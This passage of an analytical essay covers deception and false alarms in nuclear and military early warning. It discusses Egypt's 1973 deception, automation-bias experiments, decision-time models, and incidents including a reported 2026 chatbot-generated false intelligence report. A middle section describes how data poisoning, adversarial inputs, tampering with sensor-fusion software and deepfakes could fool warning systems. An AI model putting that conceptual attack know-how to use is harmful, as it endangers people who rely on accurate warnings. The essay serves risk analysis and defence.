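Another message from Marwan, in the early hours of October 6, finally changed the estimate. He gave the plan a 99 percent chance of going ahead, according to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, but his start time was off by four hours.

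Israel's best decisions did not depend on seeing through the deception. The chief of staff, David Elazar, accepted the estimate that war was unlikely but still canceled leave, put the air force on full alert and sent the rest of a tank brigade to the Golan. Gawrych credits those reinforcements with saving the Golan from capture. The Agranat Commission thought Elazar should also have recommended a partial call-up of reserves at the start of that week, to match the opposing forces whatever their intentions.

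### Ways to deceive software

Egypt's exercises worked much like what computer scientists now call data poisoning, in which an adversary plants misleading examples in the data from which software learns. Suppose troops mass at a border before 90 percent of attacks and in 2 percent of ordinary weeks, a likelihood ratio of 45. If the adversary then holds enough exercises there that troops mass in 25 percent of ordinary weeks, the ratio drops to 3.6. Software retrained on recent records would correctly give massed troops less weight, because they have become weak evidence. The adversary can do this without access to anyone's computers. Analysts can only look for signs of attack that the exercises still leave out, such as the evacuation of families.

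Other kinds of poisoning require access, for example to a simulator or to the labels on stored recordings. An adversary with such access could train the software to ignore one particular pattern. Ordinary testing might never reveal this, because the pattern would appear only in the attack.

Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that trained software misclassifies them. A laboratory researcher can usually change an image directly and try many times. Someone hiding a missile would have to change what a satellite records from orbit, in varying weather and probably without a copy of the software. These conditions make success less likely, but they also make it hard for the defender to rule out. *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (2022) models an attacker who distorts what a detector receives, and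 notes that the detector can't directly measure how well it would do on undistorted data.

Synthetic media are video, audio or text that AI has generated. Shanahan warns that adversaries could fake statements by leaders during a crisis, or use language models to produce disinformation that manipulates the indicators on which strategic warning relies. Erin Dumbacher (2025) raises similar fears in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*. According to Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat*, she is most concerned about convincing fakes combined with automated early warning. A video of a president announcing an attack used to be hard to fake, but now it is only about as trustworthy as the channel that delivered it. People may also doubt real videos, so a leader who appears on screen to deny an attack may not convince anyone.

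These arguments are about what could happen, since there seems to be no public case of anyone using adversarial inputs, poisoned data or synthetic media to fool a nuclear warning system. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, bases his concern on weaknesses inherent in the technology. The nearest field evidence is older and comes from false flags in cyber conflict. In a case that Baliga and colleagues cite, the Russian agencies that stole Democratic Party files in 2016 posed as a lone Romanian hacker, but US authorities still identified them. Such cases suggest that these deceptions are often discovered, although any that fully succeeded would be missing from the record. In missile warning, a deception that lasted only ten minutes could succeed even if it was discovered later.

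### Why deception is hard, and where the obstacles fail

Physical signs are the best protection against fakes. To make an infrared satellite detect a false missile launch, a deceiver has to burn something very like a rocket motor, and faking a large attack means burning hundreds. But a deceiver who can alter the data after it leaves the sensor doesn't need to burn anything. In 1979 a test tape accidentally put more than 200 missiles on NORAD's screens, and an intruder in the right computer might do the same on purpose.

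A costly signal also adds less expense when a state has other reasons to take the same action. Moving an army to the Suez Canal was expensive, but Egypt needed to train its army anyway, so the deception added little expense. Missile tests offer similar cover.

Using several types of sensor forces a deceiver to fool them all consistently, but how much this helps depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a deceiver has a 10 percent chance of fooling each of two independent sensors. If an alarm requires both sensors, faking an attack works only 1 percent of the time, but hiding one works 19 percent of the time, because fooling either sensor is enough. If either sensor can raise the alarm alone, faking an attack works 19 percent of the time and hiding one works 1 percent of the time. An intruder who gains access to the software that merges the data may not need to fool any sensor.

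Software that looks for signs of deception can also help. Pawlick and colleagues find that detectors tuned to catch more lies encourage more honesty than those tuned to make few false accusations. But in some of their numerical results the deceiver gained from a highly accurate detector, perhaps because a receiver who trusts the detector is easier to fool with any lie that gets past it.

The strongest deterrent to faking a nuclear attack is that the victim might fire back. The risk of retaliation deters only false alarms large enough to prompt a launch. It doesn't discourage an adversary from hiding a real attack, or from causing a series of minor alarms, each too small to be dangerous.

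The threat of retaliation offers little protection against a third party, who would expect the retaliation to fall on somebody else. Baliga and colleagues find that the most attractive attackers to impersonate are already aggressive and launch attacks that are easy to detect and attribute. In a nuclear crisis, that describes the main rival. If a real attack and a convincing provocation each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on a crisis day, evidence that fits both equally well can't make the attack more than about 50 percent likely.

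The third party could also be a private group or a few individuals. In 1998, three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into US military networks. The Department of Defense traced the intrusions to Abu Dhabi, at first blamed Iraq, and sent a strike team. Faking a missile attack would be far harder, but a group with no territory to lose would have less reason than a government to hesitate.

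For cyberattacks, Baliga and colleagues suggest that the best policy may be to promise a weaker response when the source is especially unclear. A similar rule for nuclear warning would make provocation less rewarding, but it would also benefit a real attacker who looked like an impostor.

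## How people respond to machine alarms

A machine's alarm has no effect until someone decides how to respond. Automation bias, or relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, can lead people to act on a false alarm or miss an attack that the software failed to flag. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. After too many false alarms, they may ignore a real one, which is known as the cry-wolf effect.

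### Following wrong advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which the instructions attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The advice was right or wrong at random.

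The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. They came from an earlier study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries.

In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the public, after adjustment for age, sex and other differences. The paper's headline figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, are lower because they also count rounds in which the advice was right. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young members of the public treated the two almost the same.

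Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but concede they can't prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the public did and were already better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right compared with the public's 52 percent. Neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice, which weakens the idea that learning about AI made the difference.

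In Horowitz and Kahn's full sample, by contrast, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, people with a little experience relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those who knew most. A straight-line model fitted to a smaller sample could easily miss that pattern. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so there is little evidence about real experts.

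The cadet study also reports that people rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Cadets rejected right advice in 44 percent of rounds, and the public did so in 45 percent. I would not put much weight on this.

The figure is based on 516 cadet rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524), so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected the advice.

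*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) found that wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists. In the experiment, 27 radiologists scored 50 breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group scored 82 percent of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and 45 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

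Two differences in study design may explain why the radiologists did so much worse than the cadets. The radiologists, unlike the cadets, saw the suggestion before giving their own answer. Their suggestions were also mostly right, while the cadets' adviser was wrong half the time. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with erratic ones. Warning software that sorts sensor tracks will presumably be right nearly all the time, so the radiologists are probably the better guide to how its users will behave.

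In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in a data-labeling task under randomly varied conditions. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. People skeptical of AI caught more errors, and attitudes toward AI predicted performance better than any demographic trait. This conflicts with the cadet study, in which attitudes made no detectable difference.

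The finding about effort could also apply to attack warning, although no lives depend on labeling data. If officers have to write a justification and wake a general to dispute an alert, but can accept it with one click, they will probably accept more false alerts.

The aircraft task is closer to warning of strategic attack because it involves military targets and a time limit. But it only requires people to identify an object, which is easier than judging whether a government has decided to attack.

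### Why a second opinion may not be one

Governments often present the officer who reviews an alarm as a safeguard against the machine's mistakes. How much the review helps depends on whether the officer would have reached the same view without knowing that the machine had raised an alarm.

In the earlier example, the system's alarm has a likelihood ratio of 990 and, on an ordinary day, about a 1 percent chance of being real. Suppose an officer who studies the sensor data alone would recognize 90 percent of attacks and wrongly see one on 1 percent of other days. If the officer's errors are independent of the machine's and both report an attack, the combined likelihood ratio is 990 × 90, or about 89,000, and the alarm is 47 percent likely to be real.

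Suppose the officer goes along with the machine on some share d of alarms. The officer then confirms a real alarm with probability d + (1 − d) × 0.9 and a false one with probability d + (1 − d) × 0.01. The likelihood ratio of the officer's agreement is the first probability divided by the second.

| Share of alarms on which the officer defers | Likelihood ratio of the officer's agreement | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
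|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 47% |
| 8% | 10 | 9% |
| 18% | 4.9 | 5% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2% |
| All | 1 | 1% |

The 8 and 18 percent rows use the rates at which cadets and the public followed wrong advice about aircraft, so they are only illustrations. Even a little deference to the machine removes most of the value of a second opinion. An officer who really looks at the evidence is so rarely convinced by a false alarm that even occasional deference soon leads to more wrong confirmations than real checking does.

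In this model, an officer overrules the machine only after looking at the data, so a dissent divides the odds of an attack by about ten, no matter how often the officer defers at other times. A commander should therefore take an officer's "no" more seriously than a "yes", which may only be deference. Petrov dissented in this way when he reported a malfunction.

### Missing what the machine does not flag

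Kahn and colleagues could not test whether people overlook what a machine fails to flag, because every participant who could revise an answer had received advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had tested this earlier, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, by having students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students with an automated aid missed 41 percent of the events it did not flag, while students without an aid missed 3 percent of the same events.

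An officer who rarely checks the data when there is no alarm adds little protection. Suppose a warning system misses 1 percent of attacks, and an officer who checked the data would catch nine in ten of those. If the officer always checks, the two together miss 0.1 percent of attacks. If the officer checks on only one in ten days without an alarm, they miss 0.91 percent, almost as many as the system alone.

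But an officer who looks every day and wrongly sees an attack on 1 percent of days would raise three or four false alarms a year, many more than the machine. Supervisors would have good reason to discourage these alarms, and the officer might well learn to wait for the software.

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, even without a machine. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage X-rays. Searchers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in 10 did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did. When tools were rare, people stopped searching in less time than they usually needed to find one.

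Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary breast screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of those cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

Wolfe's group later attributed the effect mainly to a stricter threshold for reporting a target, not to worse eyesight or skill. Some strictness is sensible when targets are rare, but it is a mistake if the searcher's habits don't reflect how bad a miss would be.

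Staff who sort missile-warning tracks face targets rarer than any in these experiments, even after software has removed most of the false tracks. Removing those tracks might make people slightly better at searching, if they keep searching. Wolfe's task is fairly similar to track-sorting but not to recognizing preparations for war, because an analyst doing that reads reports over weeks and has no single picture to search.

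### Ignoring alarms after false ones

Most evidence on the cry-wolf effect comes from tornado warnings. Forecasters measure a false-alarm *ratio*, which is the share of warnings that turn out to be false, or one minus the predictive value. The ratio for tornado warnings in the United States is about 75 percent.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the local false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people, other things being equal. The natural explanation is that people who had experienced many false warnings were slower to take shelter.

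*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such pattern in surveys about tornado warnings of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they took shelter, and it was unrelated to their guesses about the ratio. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to protect themselves.

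Deaths are a more objective measure than survey answers. But regions with many false alarms may differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter's statistics did not capture, and it is unclear how a false-alarm ratio that residents can't estimate would change their behavior. The cry-wolf effect in tornado warning is plausible but not settled.

Laboratory results are clearer. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted people's work with alarms of known reliability. About nine in ten participants responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were real, answering about half of them when half were real. Officers who responded this way to an attack alarm that was right 1 percent of the time would act on one alarm in 100. If a 0.1 percent chance of attack is enough to justify raising readiness, they should act on all 100, because each alarm indicates a 1 percent chance.

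Warning crews differ from both groups because they train for the job and their superiors can order a response to every alarm. But they also see far more false alarms than a household in Alabama does, and professionals can still silence a noisy alarm, as the sailor on the Stark did with a missile alarm.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. On March 23, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as a missile aimed at its radar, and the crew, which had about a minute to decide, fired. On April 2, another battery misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

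The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on recognizing threats rather than spotting false alarms. The equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly was also faulty, so this was only partly a failure of judgment. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software.

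The board also described a base-rate problem. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. The batteries mistakenly shot down two aircraft, or one per about 20,000 sorties, which would be a low false-alarm rate in most fields.

### The Chinese ship, 2026

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September 2026, describes an incident from that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated through the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. US forces prepared to intercept the ship.

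The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command gave intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest to a chatbot. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation.

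This whole account comes from four anonymous people who spoke to CNN. Two described the boarding party and two described the aircraft, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Many outlets carried the story, but they all repeated CNN's report, so they don't independently confirm it. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's requests for comment.

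Important facts are missing. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say where the ship was bound. Nobody has said publicly whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst with catching the mistake, while the other accounts credit officials.

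Three senior Democratic senators asked that inspectors general have unrestricted access to investigate this and another reported failure, a strike in Iran in which an AI targeting platform relied on outdated map data. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish either failure. No findings seem to be public.

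One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. Either claim could be true, but a boarding is several steps from a war and many more from a nuclear one, and nobody knows how China would have reacted. The incident is better evidence of how far a false report can spread than of how close the two countries came to fighting.

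The analyst's mistake looks like ordinary automation bias. The officers who received the report made a different mistake, because they apparently had no reason to think that AI was involved. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, suggests that the familiar format made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. West Point's cadets adjusted their trust in an adviser to what they knew about its testing, which readers of a report can't do if they don't know that a machine contributed to it.

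Considering the base rate might have prompted an earlier check. Suppose that one cargo in 10,000 contained parts for nuclear weapons, and that the chatbot correctly flagged 90 percent of those cargoes and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest. A flagged cargo would then have less than a 1 percent chance of containing such parts. The analyst may have had other reasons to suspect this ship, which would raise the figure. Even so, someone needed to check the claim against the manifest before armed men set out, and there was time to do it.

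### What human-control commitments cover

Nuclear states' promises about AI are mostly about who decides to launch. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is not binding, and Biden has since left office. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that it was not yet clear whether later administrations would follow through.

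Britain, France and the United States had made a broader promise in a 2022 paper for the United Nations, to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" would cover attack warning, although the paper does not mention AI. A draft of the US State Department's declaration on military AI contained similar wording, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea were not parties to either the 2022 paper or the 2024 agreement.

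These commitments are worth having because a machine that can launch missiles by itself could start a war over a false alarm. Shanahan considers that danger well understood and relatively easy to prohibit. But a president could still order a launch because of a false report without breaking these commitments. In the case of the Chinese ship, people wrote the query, sent the report, planned the boarding and called it off, so a rule requiring human control over the operation would not have prevented any of it.

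Even with the word "informing", the commitment lets a government fairly say that a human was involved when an officer approves what software has already filtered or summarized. The table above suggests that such involvement may be worth little. A stronger commitment would require someone to judge the evidence before seeing the machine's conclusion, and would require every report to state where AI contributed to it.

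It is also unclear which systems the promises cover. Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. In the same month, the Space Force accepted missile-warning software whose developer advertises machine learning throughout. These facts conflict only if warning software counts as part of nuclear command, and a government can decide that in whichever way suits it.

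### Training, delay and raw data

Training helps most when it includes the machine's failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested only 24 people in a simulated control room, but found that those who had seen the machine fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterward, though still not completely. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced misses during long stretches when targets were rare.

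Airports apply a similar idea by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Missile-warning centers can't safely copy this, because simulated attacks on live screens caused the false alarm of November 1979. They would have to hold practice sessions on separate equipment, where crews would know that the attacks were simulated.

Some evidence also supports delaying the machine's verdict. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they saw or accepted an AI's advice, including asking for their own decision first. In an experiment with 199 participants, these methods reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. Participants liked the most effective methods least, so an agency that chose a display based on staff preferences might choose a worse one.

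Showing people the machine's answer only after they have given their own does not remove its influence. In the aircraft experiment, cadets and members of the public all answered first, and some still abandoned a right answer when the AI contradicted it. The center should therefore record the officer's first judgment and send it up the chain of command with the machine's. Only the first judgment can serve as a second detector, because the machine may have influenced the revised one. The added time may be acceptable for an intelligence report but not for a missile ten minutes away.

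Raw measurements helped officers dismiss false alarms in 1979 and 1980, because the sensors showed nothing. They help less when people misread them, as the crew of the Vincennes may have done. Kahn and colleagues describe that mistake as algorithm aversion, but stress could explain it equally well, and more trust in computers would not have relieved the stress.

People need to see the measurements as well as any AI-written explanation, because the explanation can repeat the error it is supposed to expose. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that designs prompting people to verify the output themselves work best. Such a design might show the satellite's heat reading and the radar track beside a missile verdict, and would have attached the manifest in the case of the Chinese ship.

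A warning center could use simulations to test which of these measures works for its own staff. It could randomly vary whether officers see the verdict immediately, after a delay or not at all, and count the false alarms they confirm and the attacks they miss. Some of the simulated attacks should produce no machine alarm, or the test would leave out the error that the cadet study could not measure.

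## How shorter decision time changes the risk of acting on a false alarm

Decision time is the time between a warning reaching decision-makers and the last moment a given response is still possible. Staff need this time to check the alarm, and in a missile attack the attacker largely determines how much they get. No known false missile warning has led a government to launch, partly because officers usually found the mistake within minutes. If decision time shrinks, it will run out more often before officers can find the mistake.

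### Where the minutes go

Marsh (1985), then a Navy lieutenant studying operations research, worked out a minute-by-minute timeline for the US warning system in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*. The times below are in minutes after launch and assume that NORAD waits for radar to confirm the satellite reports.

| | Land-based missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites report a launch | 2 | 2 |
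| Radar confirms it | 5.5 to 9.5 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
| NORAD gives its assessment | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| Last moment to order a launch | 27 | 9 |
| Impact | 30 | 12 |
| Time left for the president | 17 to 21 | 0 to 3 |

Crews need three minutes to decode a launch order, check it and fire, so the order must come at least three minutes before impact. Marsh thought six minutes was more realistic, given the shock of receiving a real order. With six minutes set aside, the president would have 14 to 18 minutes to respond to a land-based missile and no time to respond to one from a submarine.

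These figures date from the Cold War, but the flight times are close to those the Congressional Research Service gives today. Recent estimates that a president would have less than 10 minutes to decide are lower than Marsh's estimate for land-based missiles. In her timeline, the president joins the conference almost immediately, but in practice someone would have to find and brief the president first.

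Hypersonic gliders ride a rocket to high speed, then glide and steer through the upper atmosphere. They fly much lower than long-range ballistic missiles, though no faster, so ground radar detects them later. A ballistic missile 1,000 km up is in a radar's line of sight from about 3,700 km away. A glider 50 km up comes over the horizon only about 800 km away, and at 5 km per second it would cover that distance in under three minutes. Satellites would still see the rocket that launched it, so the first warning would come as early as it does for a ballistic missile. But a government that waited for a radar near the target to confirm the attack might get that confirmation too late to launch.

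### Why launch under attack sets the deadline

Launch under attack means firing missiles after warning of an incoming strike but before the strike destroys them. It matters most for missiles in silos, because the attacker knows where the silos are. Submarines hidden at sea can fire days later, and bombers can take off on a warning and come back. The deadline of a few minutes therefore applies only to launching silo missiles before they are hit.

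Marsh uses "launch under attack" for a launch that requires satellites and radar to agree, and "launch on warning" for one that requires a report from only one of them. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) assume that the United States and Russia would wait for both systems to report an attack in calm times but would act on a report from one in a crisis. Podvig's project, however, maintains that Moscow would not launch before nuclear explosions on its territory.

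Accepting weaker evidence could give leaders a few more minutes to decide. Barrett and colleagues use estimates from the 1980s in which a US president facing land-based missiles would most likely have about 15 minutes if both sensors had to agree and 20 if one was enough. A Russian leader would have about 11 or 16 minutes. Against submarine-launched missiles, relying on one sensor would give the US president about three minutes instead of none, but the Russian leader would still have none.

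If shorter decision time leaves no chance to check an alarm against a second sensor, the risk of acting on a false alarm could be much higher. Marsh estimated that serious false alarms on a single system occurred about once a year. If false alarms on different sensors are independent, two would overlap for long enough to carry out a launch only about once in 19,500 years. If one in 100 of the yearly alarms had a cause that affected both sensors, a double false alarm would occur about once a century, which is still 100 times rarer than a single one.

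### Evidence against the clock

During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald developed sequential testing, in which the tester adds up evidence as it arrives and stops when the total crosses an upper threshold for one conclusion or a lower threshold for the other. The number of observations is not fixed in advance.

The natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a convenient unit, because independent pieces of evidence then add together instead of multiplying:

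log odds now = log odds at the start + sum of the log likelihood ratios

On an ordinary day in the illustrative case, the odds of an attack are about 1 to 100,000, which has a natural logarithm of −11.5. If evidence from a real attack adds 2 to this logarithm each minute, the total after seven minutes is −11.5 + 14 = 2.5, or odds of about 12 to 1 that the attack is real. After three and a half minutes, the total is −4.5, or odds of 1 to 91. In Marsh's submarine timeline, seven minutes is the time between the first satellite report and the last useful launch order.

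Halving the time therefore weakens the evidence by much more than half. The likelihood ratio falls from about 1.2 million at seven minutes to its square root, about 1,100, at three and a half minutes.

The time needed also depends on the response. The table uses the earlier thresholds of 0.1 percent for raising readiness and 99 percent for launching missiles.

| Chance of attack beforehand | Minutes to justify raising readiness | Minutes to justify a launch |
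|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (ordinary day) | 2.3 | 8.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 (crisis) | 0 | 5.8 |

If the deadline arrives after five minutes, the evidence justifies raising readiness but not launching, even in a crisis and even though the attack is real. A deadline limits the time for gathering evidence but doesn't lower the probability at which a launch makes sense. A leader who launches because time is running out, while the probability is still below that threshold, is acting on evidence that would have been too weak without the deadline.

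Waiting is harmful because it can mean losing the silos, but the threshold already includes this loss in the harm from a miss. A government that thinks the loss is larger should set a lower threshold in advance, when it has time to consider how that would affect the risk of a mistaken launch.

In practice, evidence jumps when a new sensor reports and may barely change in between. If sunlight has caused a satellite to report a rocket, another minute of the same sunlight adds almost no information, and an official who counted it as new evidence would grow more confident in a false alarm. Wald's method works for repeated measurements only if the calculation accounts for errors they share.

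### To warn or to wait before Pearl Harbor

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) considers an analyst who must decide whether to warn now or wait. Waiting brings more evidence and postpones the burden of an alert, but a warning is useless if it leaves less time than the response requires.

They apply their model to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. US Navy analysts expected war but did not know where Japan's aircraft carriers would strike. On November 26 a naval radio station reported that the carriers still seemed to be in home waters. After that, the carriers kept radio silence. The model divides the Pacific into triangles and estimates every 12 hours which triangle the carriers are in. Each half-day of silence shifts the estimates, because silence would be more likely in some places than others.

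The model starts with an 85.5 percent chance that the carriers' target is Manila Bay in the Philippines and a 9.5 percent chance that it is Oahu. Even on December 6, it gives only a 2.5 percent chance of an attack on Oahu within a week. But it recommends an alert for Oahu on December 2, when that chance is much smaller.

This is because Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that an unwarned strike on Oahu would do 100,000 times as much harm as an alert there, so an alert is worthwhile once the probability of a strike reaches roughly 1 in 100,000. They also assume that the fleet needed two days' notice. An alert could have sent the ships to sea, which would have disrupted training but done little lasting harm.

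This doesn't show that a better method would have saved the fleet. The date of the alert depends on the cost estimates, which Blum and Paté-Cornell chose from their own "sense of history" because the historical record contains none. They also knew the outcome, whereas naval intelligence at the time took the silence as a sign that the carriers were still at home.

The model also assumes the attack will eventually come, so an alert can be premature but never false. That assumption was reasonable for war with Japan in late 1941, but it would be a poor one for nuclear war, where almost all alarms so far have been false. The model's reasoning about timing still applies to nuclear war. A government can take minor, reversible steps early, but it should use all the time available before taking an irreversible one.

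### Alarms that outlast the time available

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modeled the danger from false alarms that staff have not resolved by the deadline. They concluded that unless leaders adopted launch on warning, they would have almost no time to distinguish a false alarm from a real attack. If leaders did adopt it, a false alarm severe enough to trigger a nuclear attack would occur about 50 percent of the time during a lengthy crisis.

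A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that there are r serious false alarms a year, that staff take y minutes on average to resolve one, and that leaders must decide within w minutes. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones increasingly rare, the number of alarms a year that outlast the deadline is

r × e^(−w/y)

The table assumes two serious alarms a year.

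| Time available | Average time to resolve an alarm | Share of alarms that outlast the deadline | How often this happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.7% | Once in 74 years |
| 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 8.2% | Once in 6 years |
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 0.7% | Once in 74 years |
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 0.005% | Once in 11,000 years |

Halving the time available makes unresolved alarms 12 times as frequent. Halving the number of false alarms would only halve that frequency, so losing five minutes would cancel out a large improvement in accuracy. If staff also learn to resolve alarms twice as fast, the risk returns to its original level, because it depends on the ratio of the time available to the time needed to resolve an alarm.

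Marsh had criticized an earlier model by two of the same researchers, Sennott and Crissey, for counting every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm and for treating retaliation as automatic once the time ran out. Officers called 255 such conferences in 1983, and hardly any came near a launch decision. Even if an alarm outlasted the deadline, a president would still have to be willing to launch. The 50 percent figure is therefore better read as the chance that a leader would face an unresolved alarm than as the chance of a war.

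Barrett and colleagues estimate the probability of a false alarm separately from the probability that leaders would launch in response. Their median estimate of the chance that the United States or Russia would launch because of a false alarm is 0.9 percent a year, and the mean is 2 percent. The 90 percent interval is wide, from 0.02 to 7 percent. The absence of such a launch so far doesn't rule out the mean, because at 2 percent a year there would be about a 45 percent chance of getting through 40 years without one.

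These estimates depend partly on the chance that leaders in a crisis would launch on a convincing false alarm. Barrett and colleagues found no applicable cases from which to estimate that chance, so they treated every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. They advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

The exponential distribution may also be too optimistic. It implies that an alarm that has gone unresolved for ten minutes is as likely to be resolved in the next minute as a new one, but staff probably resolve the easy alarms first and are left with the hard ones. If 95 percent of alarms take one minute on average to resolve and 5 percent take 21 minutes, the overall average is still two minutes, but an alarm outlasts the ten-minute limit about once in 16 years instead of once in 74.

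### The Gettysburg, 2024

On the night of December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 jets returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the second missed another by one or two plane lengths. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), which summarizes the Navy's investigation, the ship's crew had mistaken the jets for incoming anti-ship missiles.

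The strike group had spent hours defending itself against real drones and cruise missiles, so a threatening track was more plausible than usual. Several sources that could have corrected the mistake were failing at once. The data link that shared aircraft positions and the equipment that identified friendly aircraft both kept dropping out. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter, and the radar plane overhead also had problems. The crew did not clearly understand which identification functions were working, so they could not tell how much weight to give a missing friendly signal.

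A legal officer elsewhere in the group noticed that a contact the group was treating as a missile carried the marking of a friendly aircraft, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and the ship fired both missiles within about a minute. In the terms of the Wallace model, the false alarm lasted longer than the time available to resolve it, although the information needed to do so existed.

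Time pressure was only part of the cause. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and investigators blamed poor joint training and a crew that failed to back up its captain. They concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available. The account does not attribute the mistake to machine learning, though Navy officials said they had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the ship's combat system, including its software.

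Shooting at a suspected missile is much easier to justify than launching a nuclear weapon, because a captain who waits can lose the ship. A president would also have more people to consult than the captain did. But safeguards could fail in the same way in nuclear warning, since a crisis can degrade several sensors and communication links at once. Alarms would then take longer to resolve just when leaders felt they had the least time.

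### Does AI give time back or use it up?

In the bottom row of the table, staff resolve alarms faster and the deadline stays the same, which is roughly what people expect if they think AI will give leaders more time. Others expect AI to leave leaders less time, and they fear the second row, in which the deadline moves closer and alarms are as hard to resolve as before. The third row is also possible, where faster weapons or procedures offset each improvement in warning.

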